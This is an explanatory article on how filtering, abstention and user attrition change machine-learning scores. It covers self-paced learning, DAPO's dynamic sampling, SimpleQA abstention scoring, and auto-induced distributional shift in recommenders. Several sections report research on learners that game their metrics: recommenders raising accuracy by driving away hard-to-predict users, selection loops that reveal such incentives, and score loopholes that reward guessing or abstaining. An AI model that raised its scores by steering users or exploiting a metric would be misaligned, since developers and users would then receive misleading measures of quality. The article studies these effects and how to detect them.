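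Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010), in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, avoided this by rewarding the learner for each example it keeps. Their method, self-paced learning, subtracts λ times the sum of the weights from the weighted sum of the losses. (They wrote 1/K for λ, but later papers such as *Self-Paced Multi-Task Clustering* (2018) use λ.) Each example then contributes wᵢ(ℓᵢ − λ) to the total. Keeping an example lowers the total only if its loss is below λ, so the learner gives those examples a weight of 1 and those with losses above λ a weight of 0.

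If five examples have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 2.0 and 2.4, and λ is 1, the learner keeps the first three, for a total of 0.6 − 3 = −2.4. Keeping all five would give 5 − 5 = 0, as would keeping none. The mean loss falls from 1.0 over all five examples to 0.2 over the kept examples, and coverage falls to 60%. The model hasn't changed, so the whole fall in mean loss is a composition effect.

The algorithm then refits the model to the three examples it kept, which can make the model worse on the other two. Kumar and colleagues point out that a set of examples is easy if one model can fit all of them, so no example is easy by itself. If three common examples follow one pattern and two rare ones follow another, the rare ones may look hard only because they are outnumbered.

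Self-paced learning eventually brings the hard examples back. The algorithm starts with more than half the examples, raises λ in every round to admit harder ones, and stops only when it is using all of them. The last round is ordinary training on the full set, but from a better starting point. The models it trains can get stuck in a poor solution that no small adjustment improves, and starting with easy examples, as a school curriculum does, can help to avoid this.

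Kumar and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training on separate test data, which neither method could filter. In one task, the model predicted which DNA sequences bind strongly to a given protein. The method lowered the test error from 35.4% to 30.8% for one protein and changed it by at most 0.6 percentage points for the other four.

### Wrong labels and rare cases

Sometimes it is right to drop an example permanently. If someone has labelled a photograph of a cat as a dog, a good model will have a high loss on it, and training on it will make the model worse. But a correctly labelled photograph of a rare breed can have the same loss, and the model should be trained on it. The loss depends only on the model's output and the label, so it can't distinguish a wrong output from a wrong label.

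In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) audited SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. They had another person answer 1,000 of the questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. When they checked these by hand, they traced 28 to faults in the benchmark, such as ambiguous questions or reputable sources that disagreed. Another 15 were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the person's, so deleting all 56 questions would have removed as many sound ones as faulty ones.

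Methods that rely on the loss alone have to favour one kind of error. *A Mathematical Foundation for Robust Machine Learning based on Bias-Variance Trade-off* (2021) divides training examples into easy, normal, hard and noisy ones, and contrasts self-paced learning, which favours easy examples, with focal loss, which gives hard examples more weight. Self-paced learning risks neglecting rare cases, while focal loss can fit wrong labels. Distributionally robust optimization, which trains against the worst reweighting of the data within a set limit, can also fit wrong labels. Telling rare examples from mislabelled ones requires further evidence, such as a second person's label.

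### Filtering prompts in reinforcement learning

Developers often train a language model on mathematics by having it write several answers to the same problem. A program scores each answer for correctness, and the training algorithm makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If the answers are all right or all wrong, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem.

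*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a training method that discards such problems. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, and the algorithm keeps drawing new problems until it has a full batch in which every problem has at least one right and one wrong answer. This step, which the researchers call dynamic sampling, raised their model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, from 42 to 50. They added it after several other improvements, so the gain might have been larger or smaller in a different order.

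The model would have learned nothing in that round from a problem on which all 16 answers fail, but discarding such problems reduces the share of hard ones in training. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 answers fail with probability 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. If it solves a problem 10% of the time, the probability is about 19%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling therefore biases training towards a narrow band of medium difficulty, and proposes giving hard problems more attempts instead.

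The filter also introduces survivorship bias into the training data, making the remaining hard problems look easier than they are. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time stays in the batch only if at least one of the 16 answers is right, so its average success rate in the batches that keep it is about 7%.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) derives a related effect of dynamic sampling. On hard problems, the method greatly increases the average penalty for a wrong answer but barely changes the average credit for a right one, so the model learns mainly to avoid the wrong answers it has produced. The average penalty rises because dynamic sampling removes groups in which every answer is wrong. These groups contain most of the wrong answers to a hard problem, and those answers carry no penalty. However, credit and penalty still cancel out within each group, so the result doesn't establish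 how much harm dynamic sampling does.

Experiments have given mixed results. *DAPO* reports that training with the filter reached the same performance in less time. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked at around step 75, and training with the filter then did worse than training without it. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) found that filling a batch could take three to nine times as many samples with the filter. These results cover overall accuracy, training time and sample use, so they don't show whether filtering makes a model worse at the rarest problems or only slows its progress on them.

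DAPO also tested a filter that left answers out of the loss if they were cut off at a length limit. This raised the AIME score from 30 to 36, because the model was no longer penalized for sound reasoning that was merely too long. But the model also received no penalty for a wrong answer that it never finished. DAPO later added a penalty that grows as an answer approaches the limit, and the score rose from 38 to 41.

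It would be a mistake to use the same kind of filter on a validation set, the problems that developers keep out of training to measure progress. Suppose a model always solves 30 of 100 validation problems, never solves 50, and solves the other 20 half the time. Its accuracy is 40%. Dynamic sampling would leave only the last 20 problems, on which its accuracy is 50%. If the model then learns to solve ten of those every time, its true accuracy rises to 45%, but the ten drop out and the filtered figure stays at 50%. If it instead loses the ability to solve those ten, its true accuracy falls to 35%, and the filtered figure still stays at 50%. Removing only the 50 problems the model never solved from the original set would raise its measured accuracy from 40% to 80%.

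The DAPO paper measures progress by running the AIME problems 32 times and averaging the results. It reports that the final reward on the training set often had little correlation with validation accuracy, and attributes this to overfitting.

### Declining to answer

In selective prediction, a model may abstain from answering a question. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. To draw a risk-coverage curve, researchers rank the questions by the model's confidence and plot the risk as the model answers more of them, starting with those it is most confident about.

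Suppose a model's chances of correctly answering each of five questions are 95%, 90%, 80%, 40% and 20%, and its estimates of these chances are exact. The table shows the expected results as the model declines more questions, starting with the hardest.

| Questions answered | Coverage | Risk | Right, among those answered | Right, among all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 35% | 65% | 65% |
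| 4 | 80% | 24% | 76% | 61% |
| 3 | 60% | 12% | 88% | 53% |
| 2 | 40% | 7.5% | 92.5% | 37% |
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 95% | 19% |

The model is the same in every row. If its confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, the risk would be the same at every coverage, so a risk that falls as coverage falls does show that the model's confidence carries some information about whether it is right.

SimpleQA's grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues report the share of all questions that a model answered correctly and "correct given attempted", the share of attempted questions it answered correctly. The table compares two models they tested in 2024 with two whose results appear in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). The last column is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect.

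| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Correct given attempted | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 20.6% | −14.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 8.7% | −81.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | −51 |

Claude 3 Haiku answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-4o mini, but its correct-given-attempted score was more than twice as high because it declined three quarters of the questions. A model could get a perfect score on this measure by answering only one question that it was sure of.

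However, SimpleQA was designed partly to encourage abstaining, so a high abstention rate is not in itself membership manipulation. Gpt-5-thinking-mini's share of right answers was two percentage points lower than o4-mini's, and its share of wrong answers was 49 points lower. If o4-mini had declined half the questions at random, it would have lost about half its right answers, and its correct-given-attempted score would have stayed at 24%. The newer model seems to have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong.

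Other evidence suggests that models can abstain more without giving many fewer right answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each matched the reference descriptions 38.8% of the time, but Llama gave false responses 30% of the time and Gemma 59%, because Llama abstained far more. Training in *KARL* (2026) reduced false answers from the same Llama model by 38.6% and raised its accuracy by 4.0%. Some models abstain too readily, though. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) warns that abstention methods can decline unnecessarily when they overlook correct but rare knowledge, so rare cases can be skipped in use as well as in training.

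### Putting a price on abstaining

If a benchmark reports only the share of all questions that a model gets right, abstaining scores no better than a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and tests of this kind reward guessing, which helps explain why models confidently state falsehoods. Epoch AI, a research organisation, scores Google's revised version of the SimpleQA benchmark this way. According to its *SimpleQA Verified*, Epoch AI tells models that an uncertain guess is more useful than "I don't know". Because every question counts, a model can't raise its score by declining to answer, but the score doesn't show how often the model would mislead a user who wanted only reliable answers.

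Wei and colleagues also combine their two measures into an F-score, which equals twice the number of right answers divided by the sum of the total number of questions and the number attempted. Answering one more question raises this score, on average, if the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right would have raised its score on average. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this loophole and suggest penalizing wrong answers instead.

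Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − k(1 − p). This is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k), so the threshold for answering is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. In the five-question example with a penalty of 1, the best choice is to answer three questions, which gives an average score of 0.46. The average would be 0.30 if the model answered all five, and 0.18 if it answered only the one it was most likely to get right.

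If a right answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0, the penalty for a wrong answer has to be t/(1 − t) to make a model answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold t. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on another scale, with 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Adding t to all three scores gives an equivalent rule, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining.

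Stating such a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, the models abstained 0.8 points less when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, although the higher stated penalty for mistakes should have made them more cautious. Larger models may respond better. Moon reports that the four leading models tested by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, abstained more as the threshold rose. Even so, at thresholds of 75% and 90% they all scored lower than a model that always abstained.

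A model that always abstains can also rank high. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult questions, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

The penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. On the same benchmark, Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, while GPT-5 got 39% right and about 49% wrong. With a penalty of 1, Haiku scores about −6 and GPT-5 about −10, but with no penalty GPT-5 leads 39 to 16. Someone who can easily check the answers would probably prefer GPT-5, but Haiku might be preferable if they have to be acted on unchecked.

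### What happens to the person who gets no answer

A rule that gives zero points for abstaining implies that abstaining leaves the person who asked no better or worse off. In practice, the effect depends on what the person does next. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) simulated a service that recommends places to go after work to 250 synthetic travellers. They defined the value of a trip as the enjoyment it gave minus the cost of getting there. When the service withheld a recommendation, the traveller chose a place without help.

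The researchers tried two filters. A benefit filter allowed a recommendation only if the trip was likely enough to be worth making. A regret filter allowed one only if the trip was expected to be nearly as good as the best alternative. They compared both filters with a standard service and with one that knew each traveller's preferences perfectly.

| Policy | Recommendations withheld | Mean value of all trips | Travellers worse off than if they had chosen alone |
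|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 100% | 0.052 | – |
| Standard service | 33% | 0.089 | 39.7% |
| Benefit filter, 60% threshold | 62% | 0.231 | 32.2% |
| Regret filter | 45% | 0.242 | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 41% | 0.377 | 27.8% |

The filters did not produce these gains by leaving travellers out of the average. Uğurel and Yabe calculated the mean over all trips, including those that travellers chose for themselves. If c is the share of cases in which the service makes a recommendation, then

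mean value = c × (mean value of recommended trips) + (1 − c) × (mean value of trips chosen alone)

If trips that travellers choose alone are worth 0.052 on average, as they were with no recommendations, this formula implies that recommended trips were worth about 0.52 under the benefit filter and 0.40 under the regret filter. A company that counted only recommended trips would therefore prefer the benefit filter, which withholds more recommendations. Over all trips, the regret filter did slightly better, although the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. At a threshold of 90% or more, the benefit filter withheld every recommendation, so travellers chose every trip alone.

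The paper's tables show slightly weaker results than its text suggests. The better filter closed about 53% of the gap between the standard service and perfect knowledge, not two-thirds, and cut the share of travellers made worse off by about 21%, not 30%. The travellers are also invented and can always find somewhere to go without help, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a rare illness may have no good alternative. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model that declines a question at least tell the user where to find reliable information.

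Abstaining can also benefit a company at its users' expense. *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) models a chatbot that competes with a human forum and learns from its posts. In one example, the chatbot answers nobody for the first four of ten rounds, so more people use the forum and the chatbot has more to learn from. Over all ten rounds, its revenue is about 5% higher and its users' total welfare about 8% higher than if it had always answered. With other settings, revenue rises while welfare falls, or the reverse. The welfare figure includes people who went to the forum, but the model assumes that everyone the chatbot turns away posts there and nobody gives up. The company's revenue depends only on how many people the chatbot answers, so the company has no direct reason to check whether the others found help.

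## Why a learning system can gain from changing its own users

A chatbot that declines a question changes which questions count towards its score. A system can also change which people use it, because those who dislike what it offers tend to come back less often.

A recommender is a program that chooses which articles, films or videos to show each user. Developers often judge one by how accurately it predicts what users will click. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) pointed out that a recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting its existing users better or by acquiring users who are easier to predict. The paper introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learning system's input data caused by its own outputs.

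Such a shift can be good. If a collision alarm works, drivers brake in time and the crashes it predicted don't happen, as its designers hoped. But the designers of a news recommender want it to predict the interests of the readers it already has, so they would regard a change of readers as cheating. An accuracy score alone doesn't show whether a shift is one the designers wanted.

### Different users and different interests

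Suppose a news site has 100 readers who each visit once a day. Sixty read mostly about football, and the recommender predicts their clicks correctly 80% of the time. The other 40 have mixed interests, and it predicts their clicks correctly only 50% of the time. Its overall accuracy is (48 + 20)/100, or 68%.

Accuracy could rise to 80% in three ways. The recommender could learn to predict the mixed readers as well as it predicts the football readers. The mixed readers could stop visiting, which would leave 48 correct predictions out of 60. Or they could keep visiting and, after weeks of football stories, start clicking mainly on football.

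Covariate shift is a change in who the users are, and concept shift is a change in what given users want. If x is the user and y is what the user clicks, covariate shift changes P(x), the mix of users, while concept shift changes P(y|x), the chance that a given user clicks on a given thing. Only covariate shift produces a composition effect, because only it changes who is in the group. Concept shift appears in the stayers' term, where it looks the same as better prediction.

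Krueger and colleagues illustrate covariate shift with a news outlet whose inflammatory stories may attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. Their example of concept shift is that people who have seen a false story before tend to rate it as more accurate, and so may become more interested in similar stories. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied concept shift in simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They argue that training a recommender for long-term results gives it a direct incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy.

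Both kinds of shift also happen for other reasons. *Inherit4Rec* (2026), a paper on industrial recommenders, lists new user populations, new items and changing interests among the causes. A change in a service's audience therefore does not by itself show that its recommender caused the change, let alone gained from it.

### Incentives that are present but hidden

An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the learner's score, and *absent* otherwise. On the news site, an incentive to drive away the mixed readers is present even if nobody added it deliberately, because those readers' clicks are harder to predict.

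An incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would learn to act on it more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. For example, a model could raise its test score by memorising the test questions, but developers normally keep those questions out of training, so the incentive to memorise them is present but hidden.

A learner *pursues* an incentive if it behaves in the way the incentive rewards. It may fail to pursue even a revealed incentive. For instance, predicting which articles will drive readers away may be too hard, or the learner may gain more by changing readers' interests.

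A recommender that has not driven anyone away may have no incentive to do so, a hidden incentive, or an incentive it has not pursued. The difference matters because changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive, even if the metric stays the same. Hiding an incentive is also weaker than forbidding the behaviour, because poor recommendations, even when nothing rewards them, can still drive readers away.

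*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) proposes a definition of when a system pursues changes in its users' preferences. It compares the policy the system learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on what users later wanted. If the two policies ever choose differently, the system is exploiting its influence. The same comparison would work for changes in group membership, but in practice researchers can make it only in simulation, because training without that influence is hypothetical. Causal diagrams can help identify incentives, but whether a learner acts on them also depends on how it learns.

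### How selection finds what a short-sighted learner misses

Many training methods are myopic, meaning they adjust the model to reduce its error on the current data without accounting for how its output affects future users. An outer loop that runs several learners and keeps the ones with the best scores can still select for that effect. If one learner happens to have acquired easier users, it will score higher and the outer loop will copy it.

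Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests" to check whether a training method reveals such an incentive. The tests are simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals. In a more complicated environment, a learner might miss a revealed incentive through lack of capacity or bad luck.

In the first test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both with a mean of zero. Its score depends on the squared error, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step, and therefore easy to predict.

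Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1 unless the learner's predictions change them. A learner that always predicts zero has an expected squared error of 1 on each number, or 2 in total. A learner that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number has an expected error of about 1.25 on that number and none on the first. Its prediction of the second number is worse at every step, but its total error is lower because that prediction removes the variance in the first number.

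Ordinary gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, almost never produced this trick. It moves each prediction in the direction that reduces the current error, which for the second number is towards zero on average. The trick's benefit comes one step later, on the other number.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% of learners with copies of the best-scoring 20%. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. A learner whose second prediction is above 0.5 tends to have a lower error at the time of selection, so its predictions spread through the population. With large populations, learners often failed the test, even though the researchers had not changed the error measure.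 Shorter intervals also increased failures, because they allowed more rounds of selection.

The second test used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. At each step, the agent either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its immediate reward by half a point but raises its next reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the agent to count only its immediate reward, so it should defect. They treated cooperation as a failure because the test checks whether the agent is short-sighted, and a short-sighted agent has no reason to change its future data.

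Population-based training produced cooperation here too, sometimes even when selection took place after every step. A longer time horizon can't explain cooperation in those cases. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that is cooperating now has probably just cooperated, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards. In support of this, they found that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, led the agent to mainly cooperate in 10 of 30 runs without any outer loop. This happened only from a specially chosen starting point. Otherwise, the agent always learned to defect.

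### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty, which determines how often it visits, and a level of interest in each type of article. Every step of the simulation works as follows:

1. The simulation draws a user at random, favouring the more loyal types.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, chooses an article for the top position.
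3. The user clicks on an article according to their interests.
4. The loyalty of that user type rises or falls in proportion to its interest in the top article.
5. Its interest in that type of article increases slightly.

The fourth step creates covariate shift and the fifth creates concept shift. The chance of a visit grows exponentially with loyalty, so a type that is one point more loyal than another visits about 2.7 times as often. Each visit adds at most 0.03 points, so a one-point lead takes dozens of visits to build. But a type that visits more often has more chances to become more loyal, which can increase its lead further.

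One experiment consisted of 20 trials with 20 learners each, run with and without population-based training. Each learner started with its own identical copy of the user base. Population-based training copied the most accurate learners every ten steps. Accuracy rose faster with this selection, but the mix of users and their interests also drifted faster, and interests changed more overall. The user base typically collapsed to a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

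The researchers built user drift into the environment, so the collapse alone doesn't show that selection drives users away. They claim that selection increased the drift. But selection might have done this simply by producing good recommendations sooner, which would have made some users loyal sooner. To address this, they compared learners at the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, selection was associated with more drift of both kinds than ordinary training, but at low accuracy it was associated with less. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive.

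This comparison is only partial evidence. Prediction is easier when only one type of user is left, so the learner's accuracy is partly a result of the drift. The experiment also doesn't measure how much of the gain in accuracy came from better predictions, different users or changed interests. The findings held only when the user types started out about equally common and the user base changed faster than people's interests.

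A toy environment like this can show that a mechanism is possible. Because the researchers control everything in it, they can also change only the training method and observe the effect. The simulation can't show how quickly real readers leave a news site or whether a real recommender would find the incentive. It also leaves out rival services and the arrival of new types of reader.

### Rotating the learners

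Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. It rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each one moves on before it can benefit from any change it has made. If a learner gives up accuracy now to make the next prediction easier, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, and the first learner's chance of being selected does not improve.

Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both unit tests. The main exception was populations of ten learners with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

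In the news simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift under population-based training, and it made learning worse when there was no selection. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies of the user base grow apart, and a recommender that suits one copy may be wrong for another. To use context swapping, a real service would have to divide its users into separate groups, and those groups would probably grow apart too.

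### Models that shape their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general mathematical account of models that influence what they predict. Write θ for a model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying it. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on that data:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

The model appears twice in this formula, in the loss and in the data. In ordinary machine learning, the data is the same whichever model the developers choose.

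A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data it produces, so retraining on that data would not change it. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is measured after people have reacted to it. To see the difference, suppose the news site's developers can choose between models A and B, and the mixed readers leave if they get model B.

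| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for the 60 football readers | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy for the 40 mixed readers | 50% | 30% |
| Readers after deployment | All 100 | 60 football readers |
| Accuracy on all 100 readers | 68% | 61% |
| Accuracy on the readers it ends up with | 68% | 82% |

Both models are stable under retraining. With all 100 readers, A beats B by 68% to 61%, so developers who start with A and only retrain on current data will keep it. With only the football readers, B beats A by 82% to 80%. Once B is in place, retraining will not lead the developers back to A, because the readers B served badly are no longer in the data. If they instead deploy each model for a while and compare the results, they will see 68% for A and 82% for B and choose B, as an outer loop would.

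Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, separate two ways to reduce performative risk, which they call learning and steering. Learning means doing better on the current data, and steering means moving the data to where the loss is lower. Replacing A with B lowers accuracy by 6.8 points on the existing readers, but the change in readership adds 20.8 points, so the net gain of 14 points comes entirely from steering.

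A model can also steer by changing outcomes, without changing who is in the group. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts the toss of a biased coin, and the prediction changes the bias. For one of two mirror-image kinds of coin, the model predicts a chance of heads of ½ + θ, while the true chance is ½ + μ + εθ. The stable choice of θ, which best fits the tosses it gives rise to, is μ/(1 − ε). The optimal choice, which has the lowest error once its effect on the coin is counted, is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model predicts 75% and is exactly right. The optimal model predicts 83% when the true chance is only 77%, but its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable.

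Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function meets certain conditions and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. But in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed cases in which this stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. They therefore recommend methods that anticipate a model's influence on its data. These methods seek the lowest possible loss, and because the loss excludes readers who have left, a service can sometimes lower it by losing readers. For such a service, the recommendation conflicts with the aim of Krueger and colleagues, who want to hide the model's influence from the learner.

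The basic theory also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, regardless of which models were deployed before. Under that assumption, switching from B back to A would bring the mixed readers back, but real readers may have found another site by then. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that other researchers have extended the theory to cover cases where earlier deployments affect the data.

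### What tests on real services have measured

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to isolate whether a deployed recommender or language model raised its score by changing who uses it, though several come close.

Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, analysed an experiment on more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, one group kept an older version of the recommender while the other received every improvement. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of positive ratings by 0.57%, but the share of plays that received a positive rating fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the better recommendations led people to start extra titles, which they liked less on average. This would be a composition effect in the set of plays rather than the set of users. The analysis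 covers what subscribers watched, but not which of them cancelled.

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on a short-video platform in which celebrities urged people to stop watching and go to sleep. The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75%, and some of the increase lasted for weeks after it ended. Their explanation is that users' responses to the celebrity videos taught the recommender to show more content of that kind. The experiment is good evidence that a live recommender can learn from behaviour the platform provoked, but it tracked what users did and saw, not the make-up of the user base.

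*Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) measures departures in an experiment on the job-matching service Wantedly Visit. Users counted as lost if they had been active before the test but never during it. The service moved users up in recruiters' rankings if they seemed likely to leave. Because it was trying to keep these users, the experiment doesn't test whether an ordinary recommender benefits from losing them.

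*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence for two parts of a possible loop, in which people choose language models along party lines and their feedback then makes the models differ more. In an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The researchers then trained copies of the same open models on simulated feedback that was either 90% Democratic or 90% Republican. The two copies of each model gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new political questions, depending on the model.

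Törnberg and colleagues combined the two parts in a simulation with 5,000 users and four AI models. Small initial differences between the models attracted different audiences, whose feedback pushed the models further apart. Randomly reassigning the feedback among the models largely stopped this divergence. Each model was adapting to the audience it had, not gaming a score. They say that measuring the effect in real markets will require evidence from deployed systems.

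Companies that choose between language models by live testing also run an outer loop. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives each user one of two versions and compares the results. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, shows in theory how such a test can favour the worse model, because users decide what to ask next based on the last answer. In her example, each model starts with 100 users who want help with a routine email. Ten in each group get an unusable draft and stop. Of those who continue, users who got an excellent draft make a difficult request next, and the rest make another routine one.

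| | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Success on difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Second-round requests, routine and difficult | 80 and 10 | 10 and 80 |
| Success in the second round | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| Average of both rounds | 86.7% | 81.1% |

The new model is at least as good at both kinds of request, but its average is lower because its users trust it with harder work. If both models answered the same mix of requests, the new one would never score lower. Here the set of requests changes, while both groups lose the same number of users. Li points out a model could also raise its score by steering users towards easier requests. She doesn't test whether any deployed model does this.

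Random assignment can help detect such influence, but it needs enough data. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) presents a test that compares outcomes between groups that received different predictions. In some settings, the test missed a real effect because there were too few interventions. It also looks for changes in outcomes, so it would need to be adapted to detect changes in membership.

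Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to two versions of a recommender and tracking everyone, including those who leave. They could then compare each version's accuracy on the remaining users with its accuracy on the original mix of users. They would also have to check whether the remaining users' interests had changed. Large services already run randomised experiments on millions of people, so some probably have most of the data needed.

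## Services whose averages improve as badly served users leave

A recommender can score better by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict, which is a form of auto-induced distributional shift. But users can also leave when the system isn't rewarded for losing them. People who get poor results from a service tend to use it less, and its developers then retrain it on data from those who remain. The average over current users can improve because it no longer includes the badly served users who left.

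*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies this process. One example is a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with non-native accents. Most of its training data comes from native speakers, so a model that minimises average error mainly learns to understand them. If non-native speakers give up on it, the next version has even less of their speech to learn from.

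### How retention changes the mix

Hashimoto and colleagues describe the number of users in each group k with one equation:

users next round = current users × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here Rₖ is the group's average loss under the current model and bₖ is the number of newcomers. The retention rate ν is the share of current users who stay, and it falls as the loss rises.

Suppose a speech recogniser understands native speakers 90% of the time and non-native speakers 80% of the time, and the share of each group that stays each month equals the recogniser's accuracy for that group. If each group gains 1,000 newcomers a month, the numbers settle at 10,000 native and 5,000 non-native speakers, because 1,000 people then leave each group every month. Average accuracy is 85% for newcomers but 86.7% for current users. The extra 1.7 points are a composition effect and appear even if nobody retrains the model. If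 the developers retrain it on current users, native speakers as a group count twice as much as non-native speakers in the average error that training minimises.

### Why an equal start may not last

A gap can also open between two groups that the service treats equally at first. In an example from Hashimoto and colleagues, each user has a number, −1 in one group and 1 in the other. The service predicts a single number θ for everyone, and a user's loss is the squared distance between θ and their own number. If the groups are the same size, the best prediction is 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. The retention rate is e^(−loss), so about 37% of each group stays.

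Suppose that, by chance, the group at 1 is 1% larger than usual and the group at −1 is 1% smaller. The prediction with the lowest average loss moves to 0.01, which lowers the larger group's loss to 0.98 and raises the smaller group's to 1.02. The larger group starts with 1% more users and keeps about 2% more of them, so about 3% more stay than usual. Retained users make up only 37% of the group and the rest are newcomers, so the group is now about 1.1% above its usual size. The imbalance has grown by about a tenth, and at that rate it becomes ten times as large in about 23 rounds.

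Hashimoto and colleagues prove that, in general, an equal start is unstable if the groups' losses react too strongly to a change in the mix. The threshold is the newcomers' share of each group (1 − ν) divided by half the slope of the retention curve. In the example, their measure of the reaction is 4 and the threshold is about 3.4, so the equal start is unstable. The threshold is higher when newcomers make up more of each group, because they dilute the imbalance, and when people are less inclined to leave over a bad result.

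The table shows how the losses change as one group's share of users grows. The last column gives the loss when the same prediction is applied to the original half-and-half mix of users.

| Larger group's share | Prediction | Loss, larger group | Loss, smaller group | Average loss, current users | Average loss, original mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
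| 90% | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 | 1.64 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.00 | 3.92 | 0.04 | 1.96 |

The service seems to get steadily better, but it gets worse by the same amount for the original mix of users. Every prediction in the table is the best possible one for the users the service has at the time, so a developer who checked each round's training would find nothing wrong.

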